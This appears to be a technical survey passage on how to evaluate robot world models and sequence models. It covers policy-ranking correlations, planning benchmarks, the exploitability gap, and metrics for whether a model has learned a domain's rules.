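*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more thorough comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras, given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They evaluated eight policies, all variants of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls a two-armed robot from camera images and a written instruction.

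The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers varied the objects, their positions and the wording of the instructions, some of which had spelling mistakes or were in another language. This produced 80 scene-instruction pairs. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The study used more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

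On these familiar kinds of scene, the model ranked the eight variants accurately. Its predicted rates had a strong positive linear correlation with the real ones but were too low. The researchers point to difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another. *DreamTrue* found the opposite bias in its baseline, which showed completed tasks after failed grasps. A team therefore can't assume that world models are generally optimistic and subtract a standard amount from their predicted rates.

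For the tests under distribution shift, the researchers used an image editor to make one of four changes to the starting photograph: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo filled in the other camera views. The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and tested five policies in them.

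For the policy that had done best on familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would lower its success rate the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and MMRV was 0.06. Both figures compare conditions for a single policy rather than different policies. With four conditions, Fisher's interval for the correlation runs from −0.58 to nearly 1, so the correct order is encouraging but could be luck.

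The researchers also compared the five policies within each condition. Predicted and real rates agreed well for the cloth and the toys. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly, which made them hard to rank. The videos still showed the best policy reaching for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

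### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. They generated scenes that paired a hazard with an ambiguous request, and kept those where the danger was clear only from the image and the request together. In one rollout, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

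These examples show that the model can reveal real hazards in advance. They don't establish what share of its warnings are false or what share of hazards it misses, and the miss rate matters more for deciding that a policy is safe. A model that underpredicts success can still miss hazards, for example by making the scissors vanish from the laptop. Measuring the miss rate would require real trials of scenes the model marked as safe, as well as those it flagged.

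### RoboWorld

The Veo study used one laboratory's policies and scenes similar to the training data. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of both. The researchers trained a world model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and compared it with RoboArena, a benchmark in which real robots of the same type attempt many tasks in different places. They ran eight publicly available policies inside the model, starting from the opening images of RoboArena trials. The 4,186 rollouts, each 30 seconds long, took about 100 hours on a single high-end processor.

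Their main result is a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena scores. Fisher's interval for eight policies is 0.94 to 0.998, so the result is much stronger evidence than a similar correlation from five policies. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight would give 0.976, so the order was nearly perfect.

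The model's predictions here are progress scores, not success rates. A VLM judge, GPT-4o, gave each rollout between 0 and 5 points, with partial credit for reaching or touching the right object. Jeon and colleagues chose this scale because the model often distorts objects at the moment of contact, and under success-or-failure scoring the policy would be marked down for the model's error. With plain success rates, r fell to 0.901 (Fisher's interval 0.54 to 0.98). This lower correlation is more relevant to a team that wants to know how often a policy finishes the job.

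The judge's scores on about 100 rollouts also averaged about one point higher than people's, and it sometimes awarded a success when nothing in the scene had moved. A constant extra point would leave r unchanged, as with Model D, so the correlation of 0.989 does not measure this error. With another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.944.

The researchers compared several scoring methods on the same eight policies. If they used those comparisons to choose the final method, 0.989 is a validation score, and the right test would be to try that method on the next eight policies to join RoboArena.

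They also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating theatre. Scores in these scenes still correlated at 0.970 with RoboArena results. But no robot had attempted the tasks in those places, so the RoboArena results came from ordinary rooms. The correlation therefore shows that the model's ranking of policies changed little with the scenery, which would be wrong if the real ranking in a mine tunnel were different.

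### PolaRiS

Jain and colleagues obtained a much worse result from a different video model, Ctrl-World. They ran each policy 20 times in each of six new real environments at two institutions, with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting scissors in a container. People scored the rollouts from Ctrl-World, which was difficult because the model often hallucinated when the robot touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.22, which means that, on average, the worst ranking mistake involving a policy spanned 22 points of real performance, on a scale where completing the task earns 100.

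The paper's own method turns a short video scan of a room into a physics simulation that looks like the original. In the same six environments, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81. The paper lists only five policies, so a correlation from any one environment proves little. High values in all six are more convincing, though the same policies appear in each. The simulation could rank the policies accurately only after they received brief extra training on simulated recordings from other rooms, so the method tests slightly altered versions of them.

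LIBERO, an older hand-built simulation benchmark, failed in another way: its scores were too close together to rank the policies. Nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well on the real robot and others performed poorly.

The results from *RoboWorld* and *PolaRiS* are compatible because they concern different world models. *RoboWorld* also averaged over about 500 rollouts per policy in many scenes, and its correlation rose with the number of rollouts. *RoboWorld* gave partial credit when the model failed during contact, but so did *PolaRiS*, so the scoring scale is a less likely explanation for the gap between their results. No experiment has separated the effect of the model from that of the number of scenes, so for now a good result for one video model is weak evidence about another.

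### WorldArena's correlations

The WorldArena benchmark includes a policy-ranking test. *BWM* (2026), which introduces a world model of the same name, lists the correlations for six models. Fisher's approximation gives the intervals:

| World model | Pearson r, five policies | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.80 to 0.999 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.70 to 0.999 |
| WoW | 0.959 | 0.50 to 0.997 |
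| RoboScape | 0.863 | −0.08 to 0.99 |
| IRASim | 0.658 | −0.53 to 0.97 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.70 to 0.96 |

The intervals for the first three models exclude zero, but they overlap so much that the models' order means little. All six models were tested on the same policies, so comparing them directly could be somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, but five policies would still be too few to make a difference of 0.008 meaningful.

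The test has too few policies. More rollouts would not help much, because each policy already ran from 500 starting images, ten for each of 50 tasks. All five policies are versions of π0.5, trained on 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the same data. A world model can do well by detecting that more training usually helps, so the test gives no evidence about whether it can compare policies with different designs. The reference results also come from the RoboTwin physics simulator, not from real robots, and WorldArena supplies training videos from the same 50 tasks.

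Ctrl-World came first in this test, but it misranked policies in the new rooms of *PolaRiS*. *BWM* also reports a real-robot experiment in which Ctrl-World did poorly. The researchers ran one policy on six tasks, including folding a towel and pushing a ball into a box, with 25 real trials and 25 rollouts per task. The correlation is across tasks, so it measures whether a model correctly predicts which tasks are hard for the policy.

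| Evaluator | Average predicted success | Average error per task | Pearson r, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 50.7% | – | – |
| BWM with failed attempts | 58.7% | 14.7 points | 0.91 |
| Ctrl-World | 78.7% | 28.0 points | 0.19 |
| BWM with successes only | 87.3% | 36.7 points | 0.16 |

Both versions of BWM and all three rival models overestimated the average success rate. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 predicted the highest average, 92.7%. The version of BWM trained without failed attempts predicted 96% success at pushing the ball, but the real robot succeeded only 32% of the time. Adding failed attempts to BWM's data cut its average error by more than half, which supports the earlier argument for including them. Its correlation of 0.91 is still uncertain, with a Fisher interval of 0.37 to 0.99, and an average error of nearly 15 points is too large to certify that a policy is reliable.

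### WMBench and its human score

An automatic measure of video quality would take less work, if it could identify the models whose predictions agree with real trials. Ma and colleagues looked for such a measure using WMBench, a benchmark of 2,989 recorded robot trials across eight tasks. About half come from human operators and half from learned policies, including failures. The test trials are separate from the training trials.

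More than 100 teams had entered world models in a public competition based on the benchmark. The researchers sampled 324,000 rollout segments from these entries and joined 20 to 30 at a time into complete episodes, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Three people scored each episode against the real trial:

| Score | Outcome | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | Accurate motion, no obvious distortion |
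| 2 | Correct | Distorted objects, poor physics or a slightly wrong path |
| 1 | Wrong | Stable, with the arm mostly following its commands |
| 0 | Wrong | Severely distorted or nonsensical |

This score measures whether a rollout matches one real trial and how good the video looks, not whether the model ranks policies correctly. Suppose one model always predicts the correct outcome but distorts the objects, so it averages 2. Another produces excellent video but gets the outcome wrong 40% of the time, so it averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and scores higher. The score also penalizes errors that may not affect rankings, because a model can get individual trials wrong and still predict the right success rate if its false successes and false failures cancel out.

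The researchers then calculated how closely each automatic metric tracked the human score across the competition entries:

| Automatic metric | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency: objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity: a VLM's rating of depth, lighting and occlusion | 0.86 |
| Instruction following: a VLM's rating | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment: similar written descriptions of the two videos | 0.11 |
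| Interaction quality: a VLM's rating of contact and forces | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency: stable textures | −0.42 |
| Background consistency: a stable background | −0.45 |

The negative results are the most useful. A model that ignores every command and repeats a still image will have a perfectly stable background, and Ma and colleagues blame such videos for the results in the last two rows. Both metrics already penalize videos with little motion, but evidently not enough. Ma and colleagues attribute the interaction metric's failure to VLMs that can't yet judge physical realism reliably.

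The high correlations are harder to interpret, because video quality is part of the human score. A metric that measured only how well objects keep their shape would partly track the score even if it was unrelated to outcomes. The existing labels make it easy to separate outcomes from video quality, by counting scores of 2 and 3 as correct and scores of 0 and 1 as wrong, then repeating the analysis. A broad range of entries can also inflate the correlations, as the one bad policy did in the earlier example, so a metric that rejects broken models may not identify the best of several good ones.

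Rollout length also matters. Ma and colleagues measured PSNR over 40 seconds for five video models without added memory. In the first eight seconds, Wan 2.2 came second with 14.4 decibels and Stable Video Diffusion third with 14.1. In the last eight, they came fourth and fifth, with 10.1 and 6.9. Giving another model, Wan 2.1, a memory of the first frame and of earlier motion raised its PSNR in the last eight seconds from 13.4 to 17.4. PSNR doesn't measure whether the predicted outcomes were right, but a policy that receives badly degraded images is no longer being tested on the intended task. If the cup team's reaches last 40 seconds, agreement with real trials over eight-second rollouts is not enough to show that the model ranks policies correctly.

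## Checking whether the model improves planning

Planning tests measure whether a robot actually succeeds more often when it uses a world model to choose its actions. A model that ranks a few finished policies correctly may still be of little help in planning, because the robot compares actions that none of those policies took and picks the ones the model rates highest.

### The planning loop

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-In-World*, describe a loop that fits many planners. For the cup robot, it works like this:

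1. The robot photographs the table, and a proposal policy suggests several action sequences, say ten different reaches.
2. A converter turns each sequence into an input the world model accepts, such as motor commands, a camera path or a sentence.
3. The world model generates a rollout for each sequence.
4. A scorer rates each rollout against the goal.
5. The robot carries out the first part of the best-rated sequence, takes a new photograph and starts again.

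Call the candidate sequences A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴹ⁾, the predicted observations Ô⁽ᵐ⁾ and the goal g. With a scoring function S, the robot chooses:

m* = argmaxₘ S(A⁽ᵐ⁾, Ô⁽ᵐ⁾ | oₜ, g)

The world model is responsible only for step 3. A miss can also come from bad proposals, a misjudged video, or a converter that turned a three-centimetre shift into "move slightly left". The number of candidates, the length of the rollouts and how often the robot replans also affect the result.

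### Comparisons that isolate the model's part

A success rate for the whole loop therefore needs other rates beside it, from the same starting scenes. Imagine these results for the cup robot:

| Agent | Lifts the cup |
|---|---|
| Planner without the world model | 50% |
| Planner with the world model | 60% |
| Planner with a perfect simulator | 75% |
| Direct policy | 70% |

The world model raises the planner's success rate by 10 percentage points, while perfect predictions would raise it by 25. The planner fails 25% of the time even with perfect predictions, so those failures come from the proposals, the scorer or the planner's settings. In a simulated test, the tester can get perfect predictions by copying the simulator and running every candidate in the copy, but on a real table the tester has to reset the scene and try each reach.

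A direct policy chooses an action from the image without predicting what will follow. Here it beats the planner, so the team has no reason to use the planner, although a better world model could change that. The comparison is fair only if both had similar training data, and the tester should report how much computing each one needs.

If the agent without the world model carries out its first proposal, the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because adding the model also lets the agent choose among ten proposals. A stricter baseline keeps the ten proposals and the scorer but withholds the rollouts, or supplies rollouts generated from the wrong actions.

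In their September 2026 survey of 160 benchmarks, Jena and colleagues found only 11 (7%) that explicitly compare world-model policies with direct ones under one protocol. Another 11 do so partially, and the other 138 don't make the comparison. Only four benchmarks turn predictions into actions and score the results: World-In-World, WorldArena, RoboWM-Bench and WorldSimBench. The survey counts all four as partial because none compares the two kinds of policy separately for each capability. Jena and colleagues want that breakdown because prediction should help more in some tasks than others, such as those where an object is hidden.

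Even 11 may be too many if the question is about controlling robots. The survey's breakdown by capability names seven of the explicit cases, most of which test reasoning. ComPhy, for example, tests whether a model can infer the hidden mass and charge of colliding objects. LIBERO-Mem does involve a robot, but the survey classifies it as explicit in that breakdown and as partial in another table.

### World-In-World

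Zhang and colleagues presented their benchmark at the ICLR 2026 conference. It has four simulated environments, and this table compares an agent built on a VLM with the best result after adding a world model:

| Task | Test size | Without a world model | Best with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: identify a partly hidden object, moving for a better view | 551 episodes | 50.3% | 64.8% (Runway Gen4) |
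| Navigation: reach the spot where a photograph was taken | 144 episodes | 35.4% | 46.5% (Wan2.2 A14B*) |
| Question answering: explore a home to answer a question | 184 questions | 45.7 points | 48.6 points (LTX-Video*) |
| Manipulation: four tasks for a robot arm | 200 episodes | 44.5% | 46.5% (Stable Video Diffusion*) |

The asterisks mark models that the researchers trained further on recordings of actions and the observations that followed. For the first three tasks, those recordings came from different homes than the ones used in the test. The other models included Hunyuan, several versions of Wan and Cosmos-Predict, a navigation model called NWM, and two older models that predict still images, PathDreamer and SE3DS.

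The gain in recognition is 80 successes, far more than chance would explain. In manipulation it is only four successes out of 200, which could easily be luck, especially as the table shows the best of several models. Without the extra training, none of the video generators improved on the VLM agent's 44.5% in manipulation. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view. Duan and colleagues' finding that models place the arm better than the objects supports this explanation.

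How much a world model helps also depends on the agent. When a weaker policy proposed the arm's actions, Stable Video Diffusion with extra training raised the success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, only about what the VLM agent achieved without a world model.

The navigation results show how much the scorer matters. The baseline had neither a world model nor a scorer, so part of the 11-point gain may come from choosing among several plans. When the researchers replaced the VLM scorer with LPIPS, which here measured how close each predicted view was to the goal photograph, success rose again:

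| World model, after extra training | VLM scorer | LPIPS scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 43.1% | 47.9% |
| Wan2.1 | 45.1% | 48.6% |

Changing the scorer raised the success rate by 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points, while changing the world model raised it by 0.7 to 2.1. Each difference is seven episodes or fewer, but the new scorer also led to much shorter routes. The main results don't include a run with a perfect simulator, so we can't tell from them how many of the remaining failures better predictions would prevent.

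Zhang and colleagues draw three conclusions about what makes a world model useful:

- **Visual quality.** Success in recognition had a clearer relationship with controllability than with how attractive the videos were. They measured controllability as 1 − LPIPS between the predicted view and the true one, so it scores a prediction against what the action really did. However, the highest success rate came from Runway Gen4, which received only text prompts and had no extra training.
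- **Action-observation data.** Wan2.1 reached 58.3% in recognition as released, 60.3% after training on 400 examples and 63.3% after 80,000. With equal extra training, the newer Wan2.2 A14B did no better than Wan2.1, which led the researchers to conclude that action data helps more than a better video generator. The conclusion is weaker for navigation, where Wan2.2 A14B came out slightly ahead and a smaller version of Wan2.2 gained almost nothing from the extra training.
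- **Inference compute.** When the planner generated an average of 11 rollouts per episode instead of 3, success with Stable Video Diffusion rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. A real robot may not have time for this, since it must wait for the rollouts before it moves.

### WorldArena's two rankings

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on video of a simulated two-armed robot. They averaged 16 video metrics into one number, EWMScore, and also had people rate the videos. People rated the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 highest, but those two models scored about 0.12 on how closely the generated arm followed the true path, compared with 0.48 for Ctrl-World.

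The planning test covers six of the models and doesn't use the loop described above. Each model receives an instruction and the first image. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which actions would produce a predicted change, then turns the prediction into commands. In another test, Shang and colleagues trained a policy on 25 recordings generated by each model. The two tasks were adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell:

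| Model | Image quality | Planning: bottle, bell | Policy trained on its videos: bottle, bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 0.46 | 20%, 21% | 45%, 71% |
| Vidar | 0.41 | 2%, 19% | 13%, 53% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 12%, 20% | 15%, 41% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 8%, 20% | 7%, 68% |
| TesserAct | 0.33 | 1%, 35% | 1%, 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 10%, 20% | 7%, 21% |

WoW has the best image quality and does best on average in both uses. Vidar has the second-best images but the worst average in planning, behind even Genie Envisioner, whose images are the worst of the six. A direct policy trained on real data succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell, far more often than any planner. The policies trained on videos from WoW and RoboMaster beat it on the bell, but with 100 trials, those margins could be due to chance.

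EWMScore had a correlation of 0.825 with human judgement, 0.600 with the usefulness of a model's videos as training data, and 0.360 with planning. Shang and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between how good a model looks and what it can do. But with six models, Fisher's approximation gives an interval of −0.64 to 0.91 for the planning correlation, so the true correlation could be anywhere from negative to strongly positive. The planning test also didn't include the commercial generators people liked best.

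### What WorldArena 2.0 adds

Jin, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, extended the benchmark to touch, to training policies inside a world model, and to two more platforms, one of them a real robot. The training test includes the comparison with a perfect simulator. The same starting policy practised either in a world model or in the simulator used for the final test. These are some of the success rates:

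| Where the policy practised | Bell | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (starting policy) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| The simulator itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

On the bell task, practice in WoVR raised success by 31 percentage points, compared with 44 for practice in the simulator, or 72% of the simulator's gain. A trained network supplied the rewards in these runs. When a VLM supplied them instead, success on the bell task after practice in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was 54.1% rather than 67.4%. A team that saw only the lower figure might blame the world model for a problem with the rewards.

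For the touch test, Jin and colleagues added predicted touch signals to existing video models. With these signals, Wan 2.2 inserted an HDMI plug in every trial, while a direct policy called ACT succeeded in 20%. On a bottle-lifting task, ACT succeeded in 80% of trials and Wan 2.2 in none. Both average 50% across the two tasks, so the average hides the most useful result, that each system was better at a different task.

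Jin and colleagues found that models ranked similarly in the two simulators, but that the agreement dropped sharply on the real robot, which had to pour water and wipe a table. CogVideoX succeeded 2% of the time as a planner in the LIBERO simulator but 50% of the time on one of the real tasks, the best result on that task. All the real success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement.

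### Acting on generated video

RoboWM-Bench tests whether a robot could carry out what a generated video shows. Yu and colleagues describe using software to convert a video of a robot or a human hand into robot actions, then running those actions in a simulator to see whether they complete the task. This can expose, for example, a video in which a cup rises although the fingers never closed around it. But a correct video can fail if the software converts it badly, particularly when it has to turn the movements of five fingers into those of a gripper. Running real videos of successful attempts through the same software would show how often this happens.

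Reka's *WorldModelGym*, from an AI company, measures what it calls behavioural fidelity: how much of its performance an agent keeps when it sees only the model's predictions. The benchmark supplies a trained policy that no longer changes. The policy first acts normally in the real environment (which here means the original game or simulator) and earns an average return R₁. It then acts in the same environment but receives the world model's images in place of the real ones. Every action goes to both the environment and the model, and the environment's rewards give a second average, R₂. The score is:

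return retention = R₂ / R₁

If the cup policy lifts the cup 80% of the time when it sees the table and 60% of the time when it sees the predictions, retention is 0.75.

Chance could lower even a perfect model's score, so the benchmark lets the model correct itself at fixed intervals by giving it the real observations so far. The policy still sees only the model's predictions.

Reka argues that planning success depends on both a model's accuracy and the planner's ability to exploit the model's errors, and that testing with a fixed policy avoids this problem. The fixed-policy test also needs one prediction per real step, whereas some planners evaluate around 10,000 rollouts. It can include video generators that don't expose the internal states some planners need. The benchmark has 125 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot manipulation.

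The result still depends on the policy, because one that repeats the same motion regardless of its input would keep its full score even with a terrible model. High retention also doesn't show that a model is safe to plan with, because a fixed policy doesn't search for actions that the model overrates.

### Why one study found stronger correlations

The weak link between video quality and planning seems to conflict with WMBench, where some video metrics had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with a human score. The results may differ because the studies tried to predict different things. WMBench's score combines how well a rollout matches a recorded trial with how good the video looks, while planning success depends on which action the robot chooses. WorldArena shows the same contrast within one study, since EWMScore correlates strongly with human judgement but weakly with planning.

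The metrics differ too. WMBench reports each metric separately, while EWMScore averages all 16 with equal weight. Two of those 16, background and photometric consistency, correlated negatively with WMBench's human score. Another, action following, rises when a model generates more varied videos from different instructions, whether or not the differences are correct. An average that includes such metrics could predict planning performance poorly even if some of its metrics predicted it well.

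The different targets are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. The interval for WorldArena's planning correlation includes 0.88, so the two results might not conflict. To settle the question, someone would have to plan with WMBench's entries and correlate the same metrics with both targets.

### How errors accumulate

Long plans put more demands on a model than short ones. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the rest of the rollout. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is:

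0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To get 20 steps right 90% of the time, the model would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a model is always right about 95% of cups and always wrong about the others, 95% of its rollouts will be right from start to finish. But a tester who measures the 95% on real images will overestimate accuracy in a rollout, where the model predicts from its own flawed images. Some errors, such as a wrong shadow, are harmless. Replanning limits the damage from others, because a robot that takes a new photograph every five steps relies on only five predictions at a time while it moves (0.95⁵ is about 77%). The robot may still choose the wrong reach if the choice depends on how the whole rollout ends.

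The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far such errors can distort a policy's estimated value. It assumes that:

- the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if the camera hides something important, the state must include the history;
- the model and the environment have the same states, actions and starting conditions;
- the policy is fixed, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the discount factor γ is below 1;
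- for every state and action, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most ε_r, and the probability it gives to any set of next states is wrong by at most ε_p.

If J(π) is the policy's real value and Ĵ(π) its value in the model, then:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ ε_p R_max / (1 − γ)²

The first term adds up the reward errors over the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second grows with the square of that length because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect all later reward. With exact rewards, R_max = 1 and ε_p = 1%, the limit is 3.8 out of a possible 20 for γ = 0.95. For γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee.

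The cup task gives a reward of 1 at most once, so a simpler bound applies. Over 20 steps, the predicted and real success rates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε_p)²⁰. If ε_p is 5%, the gap can be as large as 64 percentage points (100% minus the 36% above). To guarantee a gap of no more than 5 points, ε_p would have to be about 0.25% or lower.

If every policy's value in the model is within Δ of its real value, the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2Δ worse than the best real one. This is because the model can overrate the chosen policy by at most Δ and underrate the best one by at most Δ. The guarantee requires the model's errors to be small for every state and action, but a tester usually knows only the average error on recorded actions, and a planner may choose actions that were not recorded.

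### Measuring the exploitability gap

The exploitability gap measures what happens when a planner does so. Let π̂ be a policy or plan that an optimiser chose because it had a high value in the model. The gap is:

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

Suppose the cup robot's proposals are random. Ordinary reaches make up 90% of them and succeed 50% of the time. Good reaches make up 5% and succeed 80% of the time. The model predicts both rates correctly. In the other 5%, the fingers come down on the rim of the cup. These reaches succeed only 20% of the time, but the model predicts 90%. Across all proposals, it overestimates the success rate by an average of just 3.5 percentage points.

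The planner picks the proposal with the highest predicted success:

| Proposals compared | Predicted success | Real success | Gap | Real success with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 points | 50.0% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 48.7% | 15.8 points | 56.8% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 45.5% | 28.1 points | 62.0% |
| 50 | 89.1% | 24.5% | 64.6 points | 77.7% |

With 50 proposals, the planner almost always has at least one rim reach among them, and the model rates it above every good reach. Adding proposals therefore raises predicted success but halves real success. Zhang and colleagues found that real success rose as they generated more rollouts, but they stopped at an average of 11 per episode. A test should keep increasing the number of rollouts until real success stops rising.

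To measure the gap, the team should stop training the model, run the optimiser with a fixed budget and record the predicted success rate of the plans it chooses. The team should then carry out those plans from the same starting scenes and subtract the real success rate from the predicted one. Doing the same with randomly chosen plans shows how much the model overestimates success in general. In the example, that general overestimate is 3.5 points, so with ten proposals the search itself adds about 25 points.

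The team also has to separate the model's errors from luck in its rollouts. Suppose ten reaches all have a 50% chance of success in the model, and the team estimates each chance from 20 rollouts. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 67% by luck alone. The team can remove this bias by generating new rollouts for the chosen reach and calculating the predicted success rate from only those.

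The same measurement works for policies trained inside a world model. WorldArena 2.0 already reports how often such policies succeed in the simulator after training, which gives J(π̂). Recording how often they succeed in the world model at the end of training would give Ĵ(π̂).

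## Checking whether a sequence model has learned the rules of its domain

Developers built the models in the previous tests to predict an environment. A sequence model only has to predict the next token, which may be a word, a chess move or a turn at a street corner. If it learns the layout of the board or the city, it does so because this helps it predict tokens. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls this implicit world modelling and cites Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games, as evidence that it occurs.

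An easy test is to check whether the model's next token is legal, but a model can do well on this test without any information about the current state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a version of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs, and a model ignores the game so far and gives each column a probability of 1/7. The model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column.

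The researchers also prove that a model has learned the rules completely if its next-token predictions match them in every position. Nearly perfect predictions do not guarantee this, because many different states can allow the same next moves.

### Telling states apart by what can follow

Vafa and colleagues treat each domain as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. An illegal token leads to a reject state that no later token can leave. In Connect 4, the state is the number of discs in each column. In a taxi ride, it is the current intersection and the destination.

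The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The shortest such continuation may be long. Two nearly empty Connect 4 boards can allow the same moves for many turns, so testing only the next token can't show whether a model confuses them.

The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at their last token. Their distinction metric uses two sequences that lead to different states:

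recall = |B ∩ M| / |B|

precision = |B̂ ∩ R| / |B̂|

B is the true boundary, and M is the set of continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence but not the second. B̂ is the boundary according to the model, and R is the set of continuations that the real rules allow from the first state but not the second.

Their compression metric uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The model scores 1 if it does and 0 if it accepts any continuation after the first sequence but not the second. Because a network gives every token some probability, the researchers usually count a token as accepted if its probability is above 1%. They test a sample of continuations because there are too many to check them all.

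### A worked example with four positions

Suppose a gripper moves along a rail with four positions. It starts at position 1 and can move one place left (L) or right (R), but not past either end.

| Position | Legal next moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | R |
| 2 | L, R |
| 3 | L, R |
| 4 | L |

Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but RR is legal from position 2 and illegal from position 3. Among continuations of up to four moves, the boundary between them contains RR, RLRR and LRRR.

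Model E starts with R, then gives a 60% probability to reversing the last move and 40% to repeating it. Its most likely move is always legal, because the gripper can always go back where it came from, so it scores 100% on the next-token test. But it accepts every continuation after R (position 2) and after RR (position 3), so it finds none of the three continuations in the boundary, and its recall is 0. Its compression score is perfect, because it accepts the same continuations after R and RRL, which both lead to position 2.

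Model F estimates the position by counting only moves to the right, so it accepts up to three of them in total and any number of moves to the left. It correctly accepts RR after R and rejects it after RR, but it wrongly rejects RLRR and LRRR after R, so its recall is 1/3. It also accepts RR after R but not after RRL, although the gripper is at position 2 both times, so its compression score for that pair is 0.

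Model E treats different positions as the same, and Model F treats a single position as different depending on the route that led to it, so a tester needs both metrics to find both faults.

### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

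All three models did very well on ordinary tests. Their most likely next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the first model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one at random, always keeping the destination reachable.

| | Shortest paths | Traffic paths | Random walks |
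|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The first model seems to have failed on most routes that included a detour. Its training sequences averaged about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which is about the drop expected if almost all routes with detours failed.

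The researchers also drew the street map implied by the routes from the random-walk model. It included streets with impossible directions and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors in following a correct map therefore don't explain the model's mistakes.

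### Othello and seating puzzles

A model can also score well on these metrics. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing Othello networks that had looked similar on earlier tests. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When 10% of the networks' moves were replaced with random legal ones, the synthetic-game network completed a legal game 97% of the time and the championship network only 5%. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games give a network little evidence about whether a move is illegal or just unwise.

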